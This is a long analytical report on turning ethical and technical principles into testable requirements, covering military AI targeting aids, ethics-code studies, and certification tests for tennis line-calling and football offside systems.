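In 2019, Australian defence scientists brought 104 people from 45 organisations to Canberra, where participants posted ethical claims about military AI on an online platform and added evidence for or against them. Participants noted that existing sets of principles could contradict each other, so the workshop report, *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (also the title of a later case study of Athena AI), offers questions under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The report, which is not official Australian policy, also provides a checklist, a risk matrix and, for projects above a certain level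 of ethical risk, a template for the contractor's formal legal and ethical plan.

Blanchard and colleagues object that the method does not explain how to get from the five headings to requirements. The developers of Athena AI, a targeting aid, had to work that out. Their software looks for civilians, protected symbols such as the red cross, and signs of surrender or injury, and warns the operator not to attack if it finds any. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which someone must make a hard decision on limited intelligence, and academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. Lawyers, ethicists and specialists in human factors then discussed with the developers how they might express the laws of war in code. The result was a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months.

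According to the case study, *A method for ethical AI in Defence*, the scenarios shaped the user interface and determined which rules the software had to apply. This work also led the team to change the AI's training and to separate the training data from the data used to check it. Each version of the model can be traced to its training data and to the requirements it had to pass. The operator can see the probability of blast damage and how confident the AI is. The developers concluded that operators need training in when to cross-check the AI.

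The case study is weaker as evidence that the method works. Athena AI's developers wrote it with people who had created the method, and some of the method's tools came out of the Athena project. They do not compare the product with an earlier design or with a similar product developed without the workshops. "Improved ethical decision making" was a core performance indicator from the start, but they do not report measuring it. Independent evaluation of how people perform with the system was still to come.

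In Britain, the technology company Kainos held "ethics and harm workshops" with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, for a programme of rapid AI experiments. A data ethicist guided the discussions between the ministry's subject experts and a group of data scientists, engineers, user researchers and testers. The participants went through the five British principles and listed a system's possible benefits and harms, including harms from misuse or from use in a setting its designers had not intended. The project team then chose which remedies to put into its plan, and repeated the workshop at later stages.

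Kainos reports that the principle of understanding led teams to write explanations of their data, model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) and "trust statements" that a non-specialist could follow. Bias mitigation led them to check their data sources. The workshops also influenced where a person would step in and what the testers would examine. Kainos names no system and gives no example of a design before and after, so readers cannot easily tell how large these changes were. It acknowledges that a team has to redo the work whenever somebody finds a new use for the system.

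The Athena method seems more likely to produce testable requirements, because its scenarios specify the correct response. A tester can show the software a soldier with raised hands and see whether the warning appears. The Kainos workshops are better suited to finding harms that nobody has thought of yet. But the participants Kainos lists are all project staff or ministry experts, so the people a system might harm were neither consulted nor involved in the decision. A team with enough time could use workshops to find the harms, scenarios to turn them into tests, and a checklist like ATRACT's to make sure nobody forgets one.

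### When two principles conflict

Principles that rarely conflict while they are vague often do once they are written as specific requirements. ATRACT's developers want documentation that outside auditors can easily obtain, but also safeguards against electronic interference and against revealing soldiers' locations. The conflict between explanation and secrecy is sharper for Athena AI, because a detailed account of how the software recognises a red cross or a surrender would help both an auditor and an enemy trying to fake one. The Australian workshop report mentions that armed groups in Iraq and Afghanistan have used ambulances as bombs, and warns that any system for recognising protected objects must anticipate deception.

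Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an organisation that has to withhold details can still publish the criteria it used to decide what to withhold. Outsiders could then object to the criteria, although they would have to trust that the organisation had followed them.

Speed and review also conflict. Suppose a medic using ATRACT has five casualties and each repeat assessment takes a minute. Repeating all five would use half of the platinum ten minutes, while someone may be bleeding to death. If the medic repeats none, a wrong result may go unnoticed. The team might compromise by letting the medic override any result at once and having the system repeat an assessment only if the video and the sensors disagree. However, *Principles into Practice*, a card from the training set made with Dstl, advises that in any life-or-death decision the system must present its information so that a person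 can judge it accurately. Showing only a coloured dot beside each soldier would save time but would not meet that standard.

Whatever the team decides, it should write the decision down at the time. The Australian risk matrix is a good basis. For each activity it has fields for the ethical topic, the risk of doing nothing, the planned actions, the timeline, the outcomes, the person responsible and the current status. It lacks a field for the options that the team rejected, and a later reviewer will want to know about those. With that added, the record for the triage example might look like this:

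- Conflict: speed against review.
- Options: repeat every assessment, repeat none, or repeat when video and sensors disagree.
- Choice: the third, because repeating every assessment delayed treatment in trials.
- Accepted cost: nobody will review an error on which video and sensors agree.
- Decided by: the project's senior medical officer, by name and with the date.
- Reopen if: more than 2 in 100 unrepeated results turn out to be wrong, or the use changes.

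The last two lines matter most, because they identify someone who can explain the choice and because they prevent a compromise made for one use from becoming permanent unnoticed. Records like this could also help other teams. In the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), the ethics panel suggested that the ministry use case studies to show how it has implemented its principles, what trade-offs arose and who makes the decisions.

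### Whether written ethics changes developers' decisions

A sceptic might say that all this writing is pointless because developers ignore it. The best-known evidence comes from *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), a study of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM's code, and showed them a short version.

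Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". In one, a developer could take confidential work home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late both in the group that had seen the code (41 of 49) and in the group that had not (47 of 56). McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code and those who had not on any dilemma, for students or for professionals.

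The study does not prove that codes have no effect. A larger sample might have revealed a small one, and the participants said what they would do, which may differ from what they do in practice. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether a code adds anything to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields, where several studies found fewer unethical decisions when there was a code.

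They did find one difference, concerning the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who recognised the story in one of the dilemmas said they would write such software, while some of the other students said they would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result gives some support to teaching with real cases, as the British ministry's panel suggested.

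Later work mostly supports the sceptic. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. They concluded that ethical decision-making had not become an ordinary part of building AI, and that developers lacked practical frameworks for it. Unlike McNamara's complaint, theirs suggests that more specific guidance might help.

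Some developers now write ethical instructions for AI coding agents as well as for people. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, 2026) examined 40,079 instruction files for these agents and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of them. Most of these statements concerned a project's developers and maintainers rather than the public who would use the software. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow these instructions.

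The usual reply to the sceptic is that developers have to meet a binding requirement, whereas McNamara's participants could disregard the code without consequence. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice. A supplier whose line-calling system breaks down too often can be refused approval, whatever its developers think about ethics. This reply seems right, but none of these studies tested it by comparing binding requirements with a code. It also applies only where a system can fail the requirement and somebody is prepared to reject the system. "Must consider environmental impact" is compulsory but changes very little, and the ministry allows teams that cannot yet meet its requirements to plan a route to compliance.

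Even a precise and binding requirement can fail. Volkswagen's cars were subject to numerical legal limits on emissions, but they met those limits only when their software detected an inspection. The people who write a requirement therefore also need to ensure that the system cannot recognise when it is being tested.

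## Testing line calling in tennis, from principle to pass or fail

Tennis offers a complete example of turning principles into a pass-or-fail test. The ITF's procedures of January 2026 set out four principles, with requirements and criteria attached to them. The ITF puts each product through up to six kinds of test and can suspend one that later falls short. It decides alone on Silver and Bronze systems, but shares the decision on Gold systems, which are meant for elite events, with the two professional tours and the four Grand Slam tournaments. In July 2026 the ITF's public register, *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems*, listed four Gold systems, two Silver and no Bronze.

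### The requirements behind the four principles

A system must be accurate, reliable, practical and suitable. The ITF arranges its requirements by engineering topic, such as performance or maintenance, so matching them to these principles takes some judgement. The table shows the main requirements that differ between classes. A real-time system calls "out" automatically, while a review system gives a verdict only when asked.

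| Principle | Requirement | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct decisions near the line | 100% within 100 mm, with a 5 mm tolerance | 80% within 25 mm; 95% from 25 to 100 mm | Within 25 mm, 75% on long lines and 65% on cross-court lines; 85% from 25 to 100 mm |
| Accurate | Distance from the true impact | Average of at most 5 mm on any line; never above 10 mm | None | None |
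| Reliable | Missed or wrong calls, real-time | At most 1 per 12 hours | 1 per 6 hours | 1 per 4 hours |
| Reliable | Missed or wrong calls, review | At most 1 per 120 hours | 1 per 12 hours | 1 per 9 hours |
| Reliable | Recovery of a real-time system | Backup running within 5 minutes | Reset within 10 minutes | None |
| Practical | Who can fix most failures | Chair umpire or technician, in 5 minutes | Chair umpire or players, in 5 minutes | Chair umpire or players, in 10 minutes |
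| Suitable | Delay before a real-time "out" | About 0.15 seconds | About 0.3 seconds | About 0.3 seconds |
| Suitable | Distance from the line at which it must still call "out" | 2 m | 1 m | 1 m |

Systems of every class must also work on a wet court and at surface temperatures from 0 to 70°C (0 to 40°C if only for indoor use), and they must not expose players to collisions or electric shocks. The ITF's 2020 requirements also included "easy manual override". The current requirements no longer mention an override, though the chair umpire must still be able to control a Gold system directly or indirectly.

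How often balls land close to a line helps show how strict these figures are. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) analysed 698 men's professional matches from the early years of Hawk-Eye, one of the four Gold systems. Matches averaged about 679 bounces, of which about 24 landed within 100 mm of a line and nearly 5 within 20 mm.

The ITF ignores a wrong call if the ball landed within 5 mm of the line's outer edge. For example, if the system calls a ball in that landed 3 mm out, the ITF does not count an error, but it does if the ball landed 7 mm out. If bounces near the line are spread evenly, about 1.2 per match fall within this tolerance, or 76 in a tournament of 64 matches. The system may call most of those correctly, but the ITF does not require it to.

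The limit on wrong calls has become stricter. In 2020 the ITF let a real-time system miss or miscall 0.1% of all bounces, which at 679 bounces per match is about two errors every three matches. If a match lasts two hours, the current Gold limit of one error per 12 hours allows one error every six matches.

The criteria for the lower classes are much looser. About 6 of the 24 close bounces in a match would land within 25 mm of a line. A Silver system that only just met its accuracy criteria would get about two close calls wrong per match, one of those 6 and one of the other 18. A Bronze system could get four or five wrong. Yet a real-time Silver system is allowed only one wrong call per 6 hours, or one every three matches. These limits are compatible only because auditors checking match play record an error only if the call was "clearly wrong", so they would ignore most of the mistakes that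 the accuracy criteria permit.

Whether the lower thresholds are acceptable depends on who would otherwise make the calls. Estimates by Almog and colleagues imply that, before players could challenge calls, elite officials got about 14% of balls within 100 mm of a line wrong. A Silver system at its limit would get about 9% wrong, and a Bronze system nearly 20%. Bronze could therefore be less accurate than a full crew of professional officials. But national competitions rarely have such a crew, and at the lower levels players often call the lines themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately players do this, so the Bronze figures can't yet be compared with theirs.

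### From the ball cannon to a live tournament

The supplier first sends in a description of the system, including how it handles a player blocking the cameras' view and how it prevents hacking. If the authorising body is satisfied, testing begins.

The accuracy test usually comes first. Testers place a ball cannon three to five metres from a chosen spot and fire at least ten balls that land within 100 mm of the line's outer edge. They repeat this at five or more spots on the court. A calibrated high-speed camera films each impact and gives its true position to the nearest millimetre. The testers compare this position with the system's output. For Silver and Bronze systems, at least three balls at each spot must land within 25 mm of the edge.

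Tests with a cannon don't reproduce what players do, such as running across the line, arguing with the umpire or playing doubles. For choreographed play, the supplier therefore provides players who can hit close to the lines on request and act out particular situations. Match play then tests whether the equipment keeps working from one match to the next. For a Gold system, this means two or three days of singles and doubles.

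The next two tests normally take place at a tournament. In the shadow test, the system runs in the background while officials make the calls, so its mistakes don't affect the match. In the live test, officials rely on it for decisions. A Gold candidate for real-time calling must have line umpires and a review system in reserve during this test.

Real-time systems also undergo a reliability audit. The supplier provides the system's decisions, the time and position of every bounce it detected, and synchronised video from one end of the court. Auditors look for missed bounces and clearly wrong calls. They analyse two matches for a Gold system, which passes with no errors and fails with two or more. If they find exactly one error, they check two more matches, and any further error fails the system. Silver and Bronze systems pass with up to two errors in two matches.

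After each evaluation, the supplier must identify the root cause of any problem, fix it and show that the fix worked. A system that fails to progress usually has to wait three months before another attempt, and repeated failures can extend the wait to a year. Suppliers pay for the tests, which cost from $1,100 for a Bronze or Silver reliability audit to $8,800 for a live test at Gold level.

The tests also define the conditions under which a classification is valid. A system tested indoors is approved only for indoor courts, and hard, grass and clay surfaces each need their own accuracy test. Only Gold systems can apply for grass and clay. A Gold candidate must perform at two or more venues, so it cannot pass by being tuned to a single stadium. These conditions are the tennis equivalent of an operational design domain, and the public register lists them in columns for each surface and setting.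 PlayReplay, whose approval the ITF announced in *PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system gets real-time silver status* (2026), may make real-time calls on hard courts but not on clay.

### How much an error-free test proves

Five spots with ten shots each make 50 impacts. Suppose a system calls all of them correctly. If its true error rate on such shots is *p*, and the shots are independent, the chance of a perfect test is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%. So after 50 correct calls, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 6%.

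A simpler calculation, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a study has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such research, warns that finding no cases does not mean there is no risk, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

At 24 close balls per match, an error rate of 5.8% would mean 1.4 wrong calls per match, so a perfect score on one accuracy test can't rule out a system that errs in every match. A Gold candidate for hard courts takes at least three accuracy tests. If it gets all 150 impacts right, the upper bound on its error rate falls to 2%, or about one error every two matches. However, suppliers are expected to fix problems between tests, and results from before a major change are weaker evidence about the final product.

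This calculation understates the evidence from the Gold test because it uses only whether each decision was right. The testers also know how far the system's estimate was from the true impact. If it was never more than 7 mm out in 50 shots, the system is unlikely to miscall a ball 80 mm from the line through ordinary measurement error. The testers can learn much less from those distances about sudden failures, such as the system losing the ball behind a player's foot.

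Silver candidates do not have to meet limits on distance, so their results are weaker evidence. With the minimum of 15 balls within 25 mm of the line, a candidate needs 12 correct decisions to reach 80%. A system that was right only 65% of the time would get at least 12 right in about one in six attempts.

The reliability audit is also short for what it has to establish. Suppose again that matches last two hours and that errors occur at random. A system that makes one clear error every four hours, which is the Bronze limit, would pass a Gold audit about half the time. Gold requires audits at two events, and such a system would pass both about one time in four. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes no more than one error per 12 hours, auditors would need about 36 hours without an error, or 18 matches. The ITF says that the limit applies over at least 120 hours of operation, but the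 audit covers at most four matches from an event.

#### Shots that fail together

All these figures assume that the results of different shots are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how doubt about this assumption affects a reliability claim. Software failures often cluster, for instance because a fault has corrupted the program's internal state or because similar inputs keep arriving. Ten balls fired at the same spot are very similar inputs. Their measurements may all be good if the camera covering that spot is well aligned, or all be bad if it is slightly out of position.

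In the extreme case, the ten shots at each spot always succeed or fail together. The test then amounts to five trials instead of 50, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 6% to 45%. The right bound is presumably somewhere between the two. The ITF would learn more from one shot at each of 50 spots than from ten shots at each of five, but that would take far longer because testers would have to move and recalibrate the camera for every shot.

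Salako and Zhao also found that, in some scenarios, a few failures can justify more confidence than a perfect record. A failure surrounded by successes is some evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas a perfect record may mean that testers tried only cases the system handles well. However, they also found that each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

#### Shots unlike those in a match

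A test can also mislead if it contains the wrong mix of cases. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. Both figures are correct, but in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the program would get 90.7% right.

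When the ITF checks a line-calling system before a tournament, it normally accepts test shots that arrive at 80 to 120 km/h. In the matches that Almog and colleagues analysed, serves made up 28% of bounces and averaged about 150 km/h, while other shots averaged 83 km/h. The comparison is rough because a serve slows down before it lands, but the fastest serves are probably outside the tested range.

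As an invented example, suppose a system calls 99% of close balls correctly at test speeds but only 95% of close serves. Tests with the cannon would give an error rate of 1%. If 28% of the close balls in a match were serves, the error rate in that match would be 2.1%, more than twice as high.

Wiesbrock proposes recording which conditions are possible and how often each occurs in use, then choosing test cases in those proportions or reweighting the results. This would be easy to try in tennis, because existing systems already record the speed and position of every bounce. The ITF requires good performance across all normal combinations of speed, spin and angle, but does not specify how many test shots should represent each.

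### The check before a tournament

After classification, officials can check a system again at each event, usually before play starts. The supplier runs the test under the supervision of a review official, who also monitors the system during matches. The official picks the spots to test. The person operating the high-speed camera should have no direct contact with the person operating the system, which makes it harder for anyone to adjust the system's answer after seeing the true one. The authorising body can also check any requirement without notice, although a supplier will always know about a test that uses a cannon on the court.

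For a Gold system, the supplier fires ten valid shots at each of three locations. The review official then calculates an accuracy score:

(average discrepancy in mm + number of discrepancies over 10 mm + number of wrong decisions) ÷ √*n* × 10

Here *n* is the number of shots, and a decision counts as wrong only if it is outside the 5 mm tolerance. The system passes if its score is below 10. Otherwise, the supplier fires another 10 to 15 shots at a fourth location, and the official recalculates the score from all the shots. The system fails if the score is still 10 or more.

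Suppose that after 30 shots the average discrepancy is 3 mm, two discrepancies are over 10 mm and one decision is wrong. The three figures add up to 6, the square root of 30 is 5.48, and the score is 10.95. The system then gets ten more shots. If the average stays at 3 mm and there are no more discrepancies over 10 mm or wrong decisions, the total is still 6, but the square root of 40 is 6.32. The score drops to 9.49 and the system passes.

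| Situation | Shots | Average | Over 10 mm | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lapses in the first 30 shots | 30 | 3 mm | 2 | 1 | 10.95 |
| Ten more shots without a lapse | 40 | 3 mm | 2 | 1 | 9.49 |
| Steady error, no lapses | 30 | 6 mm | 0 | 0 | 10.95 |
| Ten more shots with the same error | 40 | 6 mm | 0 | 0 | 9.49 |

The first system passes even though it has broken the Gold requirements that no discrepancy exceed 10 mm and that every decision outside the tolerance be correct. There is a reasonable case for some leniency, because a check with 30 shots is noisy and withdrawing a system on the morning of a tournament over one odd measurement would cause its own problems. More clean shots are also evidence that the lapses were rare.

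The second system's pass is harder to defend. Its average error is 6 mm at every location, above the Gold limit of 5 mm. We learn nothing new about it from the extra shots, yet they turn a fail into a pass because the formula divides the average by √*n*, even though an average does not grow with the number of shots. For a system with no lapses, the permitted average in millimetres is √*n*, which is just under 5.5 mm after 30 shots, 6.3 mm after 40 and 6.7 mm after 45.

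The formula also adds millimetres to counts, so one wrong decision counts as much as 1 mm of average error. A system with an average error of 2 mm could make three wrong decisions in 30 shots and still pass at the first attempt. A single bad shot can also count twice, once for being more than 10 mm out and once for the wrong decision. Almog and colleagues quote Hawk-Eye's own figure for its average error, 3.6 mm. At that average, the test allows one count of either kind in 30 shots, and a second would send it to a fourth location.

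Comparing each figure with its own limit would be clearer: the average with 5 mm, the largest discrepancy with 10 mm, and the number of wrong decisions with the number the ITF will accept in a short test. The single score is convenient for an official with little time before a match, but it doesn't show which requirement the system has missed.

### Fault points, strikes and suspension

During a tournament, the review official records malfunctions in a log, and each costs a set number of points.

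| Fault | Points |
|---|---|
| The wrong player receives a point | 50 |
| The system is down and play stops | 20 for up to 15 minutes, 30 for up to 30 minutes, 100 for every 15 minutes after that |
| Neither the main nor the spare system tracks the ball | 20 |
| A random or clearly wrong "out" or "fault" call | 10 |
| A missing or late call, and the chair umpire steps in | 10 |
| A late call, and the chair umpire does not step in | 2.5 |

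A Gold system may incur two penalty points per completed match, so its limit for a 64-match tournament is 128. Each wrongly awarded point adds 50, so the system stays within the limit with two such errors but exceeds it with three. A Silver system may incur five penalty points per match, or 320 for the same tournament, which allows six wrongly awarded points. The ITF states no allowance for Bronze.

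The Gold allowance fits the limit on wrong calls fairly well. Sixty-four matches of two hours each are 128 hours of play, so a limit of one error per 12 hours allows about 11 errors. At 10 points each, these add up to 110 points. However, the allowance depends only on the number of matches, so a system can use it all in a single final. The log also depends on officials noticing faults. At Wimbledon in 2025, according to Sky Sports, part of the system was off for a whole game before anyone realised.

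Long stoppages count heavily against a system under this scheme, which gives suppliers a reason to provide the backup that Gold real-time systems must have. The backup must restore service within five minutes, and the ITF says it should cover cases such as power cuts. A venue still needs a plan for when both the system and its backup fail. The WTA reported that when a power cut hit a tournament in Madrid, the chair umpire agreed to call the lines so that a match could finish.

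If a system exceeds its allowance, or fails an accuracy check or audit, the authorising body tells the supplier that it intends to impose a strike. The supplier then has two weeks to show that the cause was outside its control. Three active strikes lead to immediate suspension. Each tournament can lead to at most one strike. A supplier can have a strike lifted by proving that it has fixed the problem. The authorising body can also suspend a system immediately, without any strikes, if it considers the system wholly unfit. A system can also lose its classification if it goes 18 months without a monitoring check.

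Suppliers can appeal against a refusal, a strike or a suspension. The appeal panel considers whether the decision was irrational, legally wrong or seriously unfair. It can send the decision back for reconsideration, but can't classify a system itself. Players have no equivalent route in these procedures if they think a system should have received a strike.

The fault log goes first to the body that organises or sanctions the tournament, and reaches the authorising body only if the first body believes the system has exceeded its allowance. According to the USTA (2026), the American tennis association, PlayReplay will call the lines at all of its hard-court ITF World Tennis Tour events for the next five years, and the association's investment arm has put money into the company. If the association were the first to review the logs, it would be deciding whether to report a product in which it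 has a financial interest. Sending every log directly to the authorising body would avoid this conflict with little extra work.

The audit has a similar weakness. Before the authorising body chooses which matches to examine, the supplier names those with missing or unsuitable data, and it can exclude up to half of the matches at a tournament. Each exclusion may have a good technical reason, but a fault that loses data may also cause wrong calls, so the excluded matches may be the ones most worth examining.

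### What the tests leave unmeasured

The tests largely fail to measure accuracy on close calls in real rallies. The cannon tests measure close balls precisely, but not during rallies. The audit covers real rallies, but it uses ordinary video from one end of the court, which can't show whether a ball was 8 mm in or out. A system could therefore pass both even if it was slightly less accurate when two players were sliding in front of the cameras. Testers could partly fix this by keeping a high-speed camera on one line throughout the match-play test and comparing every close bounce it recorded with the system's call.

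The tests also do not establish that a system will work at another venue. The ITF says that classification reflects the locations and conditions on the days of testing, that it cannot test every scenario, and that users should check performance at their own venue. ITF's *Bolt6 Completes Evaluation for Live Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2023) reports that another Gold supplier passed its hard-court evaluation, and that the evaluation committee recommended testing in each stadium before use, as it does for all systems. The ITF also gives end users no warranty, so a tournament that skips its own check is relying on tests done on another court.

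On clay, players can compare the ball's mark with the system's call. In Reuters' *Rybakina hits out at line‑calling system after Madrid row*, Elena Rybakina said she no longer trusted the system after it gave her opponent an ace although the mark appeared well out. The ITF's tests could not have settled her complaint, because they measure how closely a system agrees with a high-speed camera, and that camera was not filming her opponent's serve. The replay on the screen is a reconstruction of the ball's path. The mark is also unreliable, but it is the only evidence the player has.

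The ITF tests only the machine, but with a review system the accuracy of the final calls also depends on people. Almog and colleagues found that challenges corrected 34% of officials' wrong "in" calls and 22% of their wrong "out" calls on balls within 100 mm of the line. Officials also seemed to change their behaviour once players could challenge them. Compared with matches without review, their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on balls that landed up to 20 mm out and 4.1 points lower on balls that landed up to 20 mm in.

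A likely reason is that overturning an "out" call is more awkward, since the rally has already stopped and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point. The evidence is not conclusive, because tournaments did not adopt review at random. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without it, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. But if the effect is real, installing a perfectly accurate review system changes which mistakes officials make, and a test with a ball cannon would not detect this change.

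## Testing football offside systems and military recognition systems

To check a tennis line call, testers only need to find out where the ball touched the ground. An offside decision depends on where two players' bodies were at the moment a third player, who may be 40 metres away, touched the ball. A military recognition system may have to identify a vehicle whose crew has tried to hide it. Testers can establish the ground truth in both cases, but mostly by staging them, so it is harder to know how well the results apply to real use.

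### The four parts of an offside system

An attacker is in an offside position if, when a teammate plays the ball, any part of the attacker's body that can legally score is closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. The last defender is usually the goalkeeper. Semi-automated offside technology tracks the players and the ball and proposes a decision, which an official then confirms. This official is usually the video assistant referee (VAR), who reviews footage during the match.

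FIFA, football's world governing body, certifies these products. According to FIFA's *Testing criteria for semi-automated offside technology systems*, testers have to validate four parts.

| Part | What testers check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Offside lines | Whether the software draws the line in the right place | The line ignores the slope of the pitch |
| Ball tracking | The ball's position and the moment of the kick | The system times the kick too late |
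| Skeletal tracking | The position of points on each player's body | Another player hides the attacker's foot |
| Alerts | Whether the system flags offside incidents | The system misses an attacker who is offside |

Suppliers take these tests at annual events. They then need to pass a final offline trial, which FIFA leads with the help of a competition organiser.

FIFA's February 2026 test manual divides the testing of offside systems into six tests (FIFA, 2026). Three check the offside lines, first using flat positions on the pitch, then raised equipment and then real players. Two cover skeletal and ball tracking, and the last is a "logic and match test". An approved independent institute coordinates the testing, and FIFA arranges the stadium and the players.

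Tests of virtual offside lines (VOL) deal with problems that hardly arise in tennis. In research between 2016 and 2019, FIFA found that the most frequent errors came from the curved surface of the pitch, distortion in the camera image, players hiding one another, and the difficulty of tracking individual body parts. FIFA's *VOL testing process* therefore requires systems that draw these lines to pass tests at two stadiums. Testers first use flat markers across the whole field, then a marker hanging in the air to represent a raised knee or a leaning shoulder.

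FIFA used to measure the distance between the drawn offside line and the true one, but the result depended on which pixel the examiner picked. Examiners now check whether the line falls within preset tolerances. FIFA's summary of the method does not give these tolerances, but an early result suggests how large they might be. Dunn and Allen (2020), in *Development of dynamic test methods to evaluate offside technology accuracy*, show a line from a 2017 test event that passed despite being 45.8 mm from its true position. FIFA launched its certification programme two years after that event, so the present limits may be much tighter. A pass-or-fail check also discards information, because a line that barely passes gets the same result as a perfect one.

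### Checking the tracking against motion capture

Dunn and Allen pointed out a more basic limitation of the early tests, in which the attacker and defender did not move relative to each other and nobody knew the exact moment of the kick. They proposed filming markers on moving players with six cameras at 1,000 frames per second, and the kick with a seventh.

In 2022, Victoria University in Australia tested the offside system on moving players, in research FIFA commissioned before that year's World Cup. Players wore reflective markers, and 44 infrared cameras measured the markers' positions to within a millimetre. The researchers compared these positions with the system's output in scenarios ranging from clear offsides to marginal calls involving several players. Electronics Online's *World Cup offside technology validated by Victoria University* (2022) reports that the system was accurate,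 but does not give its average error. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the system can separate players 2 cm apart or only those 10 cm apart.

Motion capture also covers only part of the pitch. FIFA's *EPTS testing process*, which deals with player-tracking systems in general, describes a capture area of 30 by 30 metres, about an eighth of a 105 by 68 metre pitch. Developers could tune a system to this area, so that it performs better in the test than on the rest of the pitch. FIFA therefore adds a second method, also from Victoria University, that follows players over the whole field but takes a lot of manual work.

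Skeletal tracking needs its own test because ordinary player tracking is too coarse. *Vector field theory in motion* (2026), a study of players' movements, used data from the stadium tracking system Tracab and cites a typical position error of 9 cm for the system. This is good enough for studying tactics but not for judging whether a toe was ahead of a shoulder. Tracab also has a separate offside product that FIFA has certified. Its tests covered 21 points on the body, according to fcbusiness' *TRACAB’s Semi-Automated Offside Technology Awarded FIFA Certification*.

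Even with perfect skeletal points, the software would also need data on the player's shape, because the ankle joint is inside the leg and offside depends on the outer edge of the boot. For the 2026 World Cup, organisers scanned every player in 3D and added the scans to the system, as described in FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026).

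### How far players move between frames

Suppose an attacker sprints towards the goal at 8 metres per second while a defender moves the other way at 4 metres per second. Their positions relative to each other change by 12 metres every second. With *f* frames per second, the change between one frame and the next is

(attacker's speed + defender's speed) ÷ *f*

At 50 frames per second, this is 12 ÷ 50 = 0.24 metres, or 24 cm.

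| Measurements per second | Time between them | Change at 8 and 4 m/s | Change at 8 and 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 24 cm | 32 cm |
| 500 | 2 ms | 2.4 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 1.2 cm | 1.6 cm |

An official who times a kick by the first frame showing the foot touching the ball will usually place it slightly late, because contact began between that frame and the one before. *A Step to VAR* (2020) calculates that at 50 frames per second, the average delay is 10 ms. For the two players in its example, that is an error of 12 cm, which tends to make the attacker look further forward.

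People who judge by eye when the ball was kicked may do much worse. In an experiment reported in University of Bath's *Motion capture reveals why VAR in football struggles with offside decisions*, participants judged the kick to be 132 ms later than it was. In that time, the same two players would have moved about 1.6 metres relative to each other. A VAR can step through individual frames, so that distance is not a measure of the error in real decisions.

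The offside system at the 2022 World Cup tracked players 50 times per second, while a sensor in the ball sent data up to 500 times per second. Software can use the sensor data to time the kick to within about 2 ms, then estimate where the players were between two camera measurements. If a body part accelerates at a constant rate *a*, a straight-line estimate over an interval *T* is wrong by at most *aT*²/8. Over the 20 ms between camera measurements, the error is at most half a millimetre for a torso accelerating at 10 m/s², but up to a centimetre for a foot accelerating at 200 m/s², and the foot often decides the call.

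### Why precision does not settle the rule

Better cameras can show where the players were at a given moment, but football's lawmakers have to decide which moment counts. The foot and ball stay in contact for about a hundredth of a second, and in that time the players in the example move 12 cm relative to each other. Officials use the first moment of contact rather than the moment the ball leaves the foot. Either choice is reasonable, and no measurement can show which is correct.

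The size of the margin is also a choice. The Premier League once explained that FIFA's VAR protocol allowed no tolerance, because "offside is offside". But the BBC's *Why VAR offside images are not always what they seem* reports that the league has allowed attackers 5 cm since the 2020–21 season, while other competitions judge offside to the millimetre. On one weekend in November 2025, goals for Newcastle and Leeds stood because the attackers were within the tolerance, although one appeared to be slightly ahead of the defender and the other had his boot on the line. Shaw (2026), in *Premier League confirms rule changes for 2026-27*, does not list the tolerance among the main changes.

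A tolerance protects attackers from measurement errors, but it also lets some real offsides go uncalled. The table illustrates this using an assumed bell curve of errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

| Attacker's true position | Chance of an offside decision with no tolerance | With 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm onside | 31% | 0.1% |
| 3 cm offside | 93% | 16% |
| 5 cm offside | 99% | 50% |
| 8 cm offside | Nearly 100% | 93% |

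With a 5 cm tolerance, officials almost never penalise an attacker who was onside, but they let most attackers who are 3 cm offside play on. The tolerance also moves the boundary 5 cm forward rather than removing it, so decisions about players close to it still depend on luck. A tolerance makes sense if a league believes that wrongly disallowing a goal is worse than wrongly allowing one. If the league considers them equally bad, it should use the best estimate and accept some mistakes both ways.

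In the Premier League, the choice of frame also matters. The VAR picks the first of three frames that shows contact with the ball. *Why was Wirtz's goal given onside through VAR?* explains that, for a goal by Liverpool's Florian Wirtz, broadcasters showed viewers the next frame, in which he looked more clearly offside.

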